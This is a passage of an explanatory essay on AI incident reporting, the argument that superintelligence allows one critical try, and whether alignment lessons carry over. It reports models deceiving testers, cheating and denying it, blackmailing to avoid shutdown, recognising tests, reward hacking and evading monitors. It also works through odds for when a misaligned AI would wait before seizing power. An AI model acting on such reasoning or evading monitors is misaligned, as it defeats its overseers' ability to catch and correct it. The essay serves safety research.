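OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company can act before anyone is harmed. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet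 the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The decision was costly for a company that had launched several models that same month. But the model misbehaved openly enough for researchers to see it in tests. If a later model passes the same tests, OpenAI may have removed the cause of the problem, or it may have trained a model that still has the problem but doesn't show it in tests. Anthropic's bumpers proposal faces the same uncertainty.

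### What must companies report?

By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had passed laws requiring incident reports specifically for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. New York has since passed one too. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state and creates a way for the public to report them too. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. China's rules require companies to report illegal content.

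Gomez and colleagues found that the Californian and European laws generally require a report only after confirmed harm, so they mostly leave out near misses. Under California's SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The one clear exception they found is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. International health rules are much stricter. A government must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, because waiting for more cases could make an outbreak impossible to stop.

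SB 53 also treats each incident separately, so a company need not add up many small harms that share a cause. EU rules do require banks and other financial firms to do this for computer failures. Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so they don't form an incident. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies track the normal rate of problems like this and alert regulators to abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud.

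A rule meant to cover near misses can still fail to catch them. Gomez and colleagues' scheme includes a near-miss test, but it excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they had labelled a near miss.

The Future Society's report recommends that governments require reports of severe incidents and offer voluntary channels for near misses. As in aviation, the voluntary reports could go to an agency that has no power to fine anyone. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and a detailed report could easily identify the team. Reports about how an agent escaped could also help others repeat the attack, so the agency might have to withhold the details that engineers at other companies most need.

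## Could the worst failure arrive without smaller ones like it?

Incident reports and investigations help only with dangers that appear in some smaller form first. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay from May 2026, Yudkowsky gives reasons to think that the worst AI failure might have no smaller version for people to study. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.)

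### The argument from a single try

People can safely experiment only on AI systems that couldn't kill everyone if the experiment went wrong, but they need the lessons for systems that could. Nobody can check beforehand that lessons from the safer systems will hold for the dangerous ones, because the only complete test is to run a dangerous one and see whether it kills everyone.

Yudkowsky compares this to trusting someone with a billion dollars because they were honest with ten. The person may be no cleverer than before, but a thief can judge when stealing is worthwhile. Suppose one person in ten would steal the billion. If those people also pocketed ten dollars half the time, passing ten such tests would cut the chance that someone is a thief from 10% to about 0.01%. If they never took the ten dollars, the chance would still be 10% after a thousand tests.

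The loss of Mars Observer involved a much milder change in conditions. NASA had run ground tests, flown earlier probes, and spent years considering what might go wrong, and it knew the relevant physics almost exactly. Yudkowsky accepts that all of this helped, since a less experienced team would have failed much sooner, but it wasn't enough for a new probe on a new mission. Developers understand the inside of an AI model far less well than NASA understood fuel and valves, so he expects many more surprises in going from safe AI to dangerous AI than in going from a test chamber to space.

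A project can also allow only one try even if most mistakes within it are survivable. Yudkowsky's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began in 1929 to hold off a sudden German attack until its army was in place. French commanders thought an invader would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. The Germans got through faster in May 1940, and France surrendered in June. France could lose many skirmishes without losing the war and learn from each one, and the invasion came gradually, one battalion after another. But France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions, so all its preparations together amounted to one attempt to survive the war.

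By the same reasoning, a developer might correct thousands of faults in an AI model and still get only one chance at the whole project. Some researchers hope that several superintelligent systems would keep each other in check. Yudkowsky doubts it, but either way there would be only one try, because nobody could switch to another arrangement if that one failed badly enough.

The history is more complicated than the essay suggests. One commenter on the essay, citing military historians, points out that France built the Maginot Line to force the Germans into a single decisive battle, preferably in Belgium, and so avoid another long war of attrition. The line did force that battle, but France lost it. The commenter doesn't think this invalidates the essay's argument. A bigger difference from the AI case is that France had allies, who liberated it in 1944.

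### Why a hostile system might wait

An AI system whose aims conflicted with people's would have a reason to wait until it was likely to succeed before trying to seize power, because a failed attempt would probably lead its developers to retrain or delete it.

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of succeeding now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 30% chance that its developers will replace it before then. Waiting gives it a 42% chance overall, so it does better to wait. If its developers were 95% likely to replace it, waiting would give it only a 3% chance, so acting at once would be better. Companies replace their models within months, which could make early, clumsy attempts more likely and give people some warning. But a system might still wait if it expected its successor to share its aims. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, warns in a comment on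 the essay that a system could pretend to be aligned while it helped train a successor with its own values.

An AI system that waited to misbehave until people couldn't stop it would not cause medium-sized failures first. A weak system may misbehave openly because it doesn't foresee the consequences, but one capable of serious damage might also foresee that people would stop it, and so do nothing. The range of capability in which a system can frighten people but still be stopped could then be narrow, and systems within it would have the most reason to wait.

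This argument assumes that misaligned systems mostly have goals that only a takeover could achieve. They might instead have many smaller goals and be less willing to wait. Agents might embezzle money, threaten users or sabotage work they disliked, and people would then see plenty of serious failures before anything irreversible happened. The danger would come later, if developers trained away all the early misbehaviour and the only misaligned systems left were those willing to wait.

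### How training can hide a problem

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and change it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people will probably survive any AI problem they can solve this way, so the fatal cases are mostly ones in which the process breaks down. It could break down because an AI's abilities jump suddenly, because the AI deceives people, or because nobody thinks to look for the problem. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator but does not ask whether it could be made into a bomb. The system gives a working design without lying, but anyone could easily turn the generator into a bomb.

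Training on human approval can make hidden problems more common. Developers show people two of a model's answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred one. A model can win approval by doing a task well or by making a bad result look good, and when people can't tell the difference, training rewards both. In a 2017 experiment, OpenAI researchers used people's choices between video clips to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

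Suppose a model has 100 bad habits and the evaluators can recognise 90 of them. If training removes exactly those 90, the model is much better than before. It will also look perfect to the evaluators, and they will learn nothing about the other ten by repeating the same tests. They need a different kind of test, such as a study of the model's internal workings, and they have to avoid training the model to pass that one too.

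### When close calls stop predicting ruin

The earlier calculation of how many close calls to expect before ruin assumed that close calls and ruin come from the same distribution. With a tail exponent α of 2, one close call in 100 passes the recovery threshold. That ratio no longer holds if a hidden cause makes ruin follow a different distribution.

Suppose that, out of every million AI failures, visible causes produce 10,000 close calls, of which 100 are ruinous. A hidden cause produces another 100 ruinous failures and no milder ones, because the system waits until it can succeed. Developers then fix nine tenths of the visible problems, and later nine tenths of what is left, without affecting the hidden cause. (These are rates, since in practice the first ruinous failure would be the last.)

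| Rounds of fixes | Close calls from visible causes | Ruinous failures from visible causes | Ruinous failures from the hidden cause | Expected close calls, including the one that is ruinous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| One | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Two | 100 | 1 | 100 | 2 |

The two rounds of fixes reduce visible close calls by 99%, but the chance that a failure is ruinous falls only by about half, from 200 in a million to 101 in a million. An analyst who knew only about the visible causes would estimate that chance at one in a million. A better estimate of α would not correct the error, because the hidden failures don't come from the tail that α describes. The dragon kings among nuclear accidents also had a separate cause, but people survived several of them and could see that something was different.

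The example assumes that the hidden cause leaves no trace. If people could catch half of all hidden attempts before any harm occurred, the first attempt would have a 50% chance of being a warning instead of a disaster. The outcome would then depend on how well people could detect such attempts and whether they fixed the cause after the first warning.

### How much carries over?

Many commenters on the essay agreed that building superintelligence involves a critical try. They disagreed about how far lessons from weaker systems or safer settings apply to stronger systems in dangerous settings. One commenter compares this to asking whether a painter will sell enough pictures to pay the rent. Nobody doubts that selling pictures brings in money, but people disagree about how much.

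Historical analogies can't settle whether lessons from smaller AI failures would apply to the worst one. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia too, but Mars Observer passed its tests on Earth and failed in space. These examples don't show which case AI resembles.

Marks, who had earlier predicted that AI systems would attempt deception before they were good at it, replied to the essay in more detail. At each level of capability there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and Marks thinks people can substantially reduce that chance by using weaker systems to study alignment, strengthen the world's defences and do safety research. Marks objects that Yudkowsky often shows how such work could fail but seldom addresses the best reasons to expect it to succeed.

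Kokotajlo treats novelty as a matter of degree. Launching the first rocket into orbit is very much a first try, while sending astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip hardly is, although a failure could still kill them. Kokotajlo considers advanced AI fairly similar to the first rocket, because developers change many parts of a model at once and because the model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The model's views might also change once thousands of copies are working together and exchanging new ideas.

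Kokotajlo would guess at a two-thirds chance of success if there were only one critical try and people were as overconfident as usual. But each generation of AI may help build the next, so there could be several such tries. Two independent tries with a one-third chance of failure each would give a 56% chance of at least one failure. Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race each other through this period, and a little lower overall because governments might intervene. Kokotajlo's estimates are personal judgements rather than calculations from data. Realistic tests could help by making a later try less novel, and extra safeguards could help by making a mistake less likely to be final.

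Small steps are useful only if the early ones reveal something about the later ones. Another commenter gives the example of someone who fears that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth of the size would not by itself show that the full-sized bomb was safe. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists relied on calculations showing that the atmosphere would not ignite. They had a theory that covered explosions nobody had yet set off, but there is no comparable theory of how an AI model's aims change as it becomes more capable.

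### Germany also had one try

One commenter points out that Germany's plan in 1940 was also a single try, and it worked. In a war, each side only has to do better than its opponent, whereas landing a probe on Mars requires almost everything to go right.

An AI system that tried to seize power might also get only one chance, if a failed attempt exposed it. The weaker side has a better chance in a single contest than in a series. If the stronger side wins 60% of rounds, it wins a best-of-five match 68% of the time. While people are still stronger than AI systems, they should therefore prefer many small contests, which a patient system has reason to avoid.

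However, AI systems might be able to make several attempts to take control, while people would have no second chance after losing it permanently. If a system secretly released a virus that turned out to be harmless, people might never notice, and the system could try something else. Even a visible failure might not stop another system from trying.

So far, AI systems that try to deceive people often get caught. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AISI tested five advanced models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This supports Marks's prediction, because the models were willing to deceive their testers before they could do so reliably, although the testers could count only the cheating they found.

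Some researchers think that a long deception is unlikely because companies will give AI agents more responsibility over several generations. The agents will still make mistakes at other tasks, so it would be strange if they never made one while hiding their aims. This argument is strong for systems that have to lie or cover their tracks constantly, but weaker for a system that simply does what people ask until it has a good opportunity to pursue its own aims, because that takes no special skill at deception.

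### What do experiments show about transfer?

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes what people would need to learn from safe tests in order to trust a system in a situation where it could successfully turn against them. The plan has four steps:

1. Make sure the AI follows instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue.
2. Make sure it is not faking this good behaviour to mislead its developers.
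3. Study how its behaviour carries over between safe situations, until developers can justifiably expect it to carry over to dangerous ones.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue in the dangerous situations.

Recent experiments bear on the third step. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Claude models that sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Teaching an older Claude model to give people good advice about their ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. The training improved the model's own conduct even though it was about what other people should do. Stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

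Training the model on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. A developer who relied only on the test score would have thought the narrow training worked as well as the broader kind.

Fixes can also carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But public tests already existed for all ten kinds of failure, so the results provide little evidence about problems that people don't know how to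 detect.

OpenAI's published results differ on how far trained behaviour carries over to other situations. In one study, reinforcement learning was used to train models in beneficial traits, such as those that matter in realistic conversations. The models also behaved better in seemingly unrelated ways and were harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts or further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker transfer. Researchers trained models on documents about AI behaving well or badly, at a stage between general training and training in how to behave. The documents affected behaviour in situations close to those they described, but in tests where the models worked as agents, it made no measurable difference whether the documents were about good behaviour, bad behaviour or neither.

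Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the work by Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some kinds of training carried over much better than others. Developers can evidently get training to carry over in some cases, but they can't yet reliably predict which ones.

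All of these experiments applied lessons from one safe setting to another. None tested a system capable of taking over, and no responsible experiment could. Good results still make it more plausible that lessons will carry over to dangerous systems, especially if researchers can explain why some training methods transfer and others don't. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

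### Are hidden problems becoming harder to see?

Carlsmith's second step, ruling out faked good behaviour, depends on what people can observe. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a case where test results were misleading. Anthropic's tests at first seemed to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0% misaligned, but the model had learned to recognise when it was being tested, so its score was poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

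Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If a model needs to write down a complicated plan, people have a chance to find it. This protection is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that help people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

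AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several of these changes. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated environments, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the testers had asked for this behaviour, the result shows that the models are capable of it but not that they would choose it, and strategic waiting requires a motive as well as the ability.

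The developers' own findings also suggest this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI's Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) traced part of the change to ordinary progress. As models get better at predicting text, they can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some later training makes them better at controlling what they do write. The researchers caution that these abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

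Monitors could instead inspect the activity inside a model, which Lindsey's team is now working on. This might reveal a plan the model never wrote down, but AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, warns that methods for preventing malicious behaviour may all stop working at about the same point, when people can no longer recognise such behaviour even if someone points it out. Adding more methods would then give less protection than if they failed at different points.

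One commenter on the Irretrievability essay puts much of their remaining hope in studying models' internal workings, because catching a hidden problem in time could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another replies that the company would carry on even after finding the problem, for fear that a competitor would catch up.
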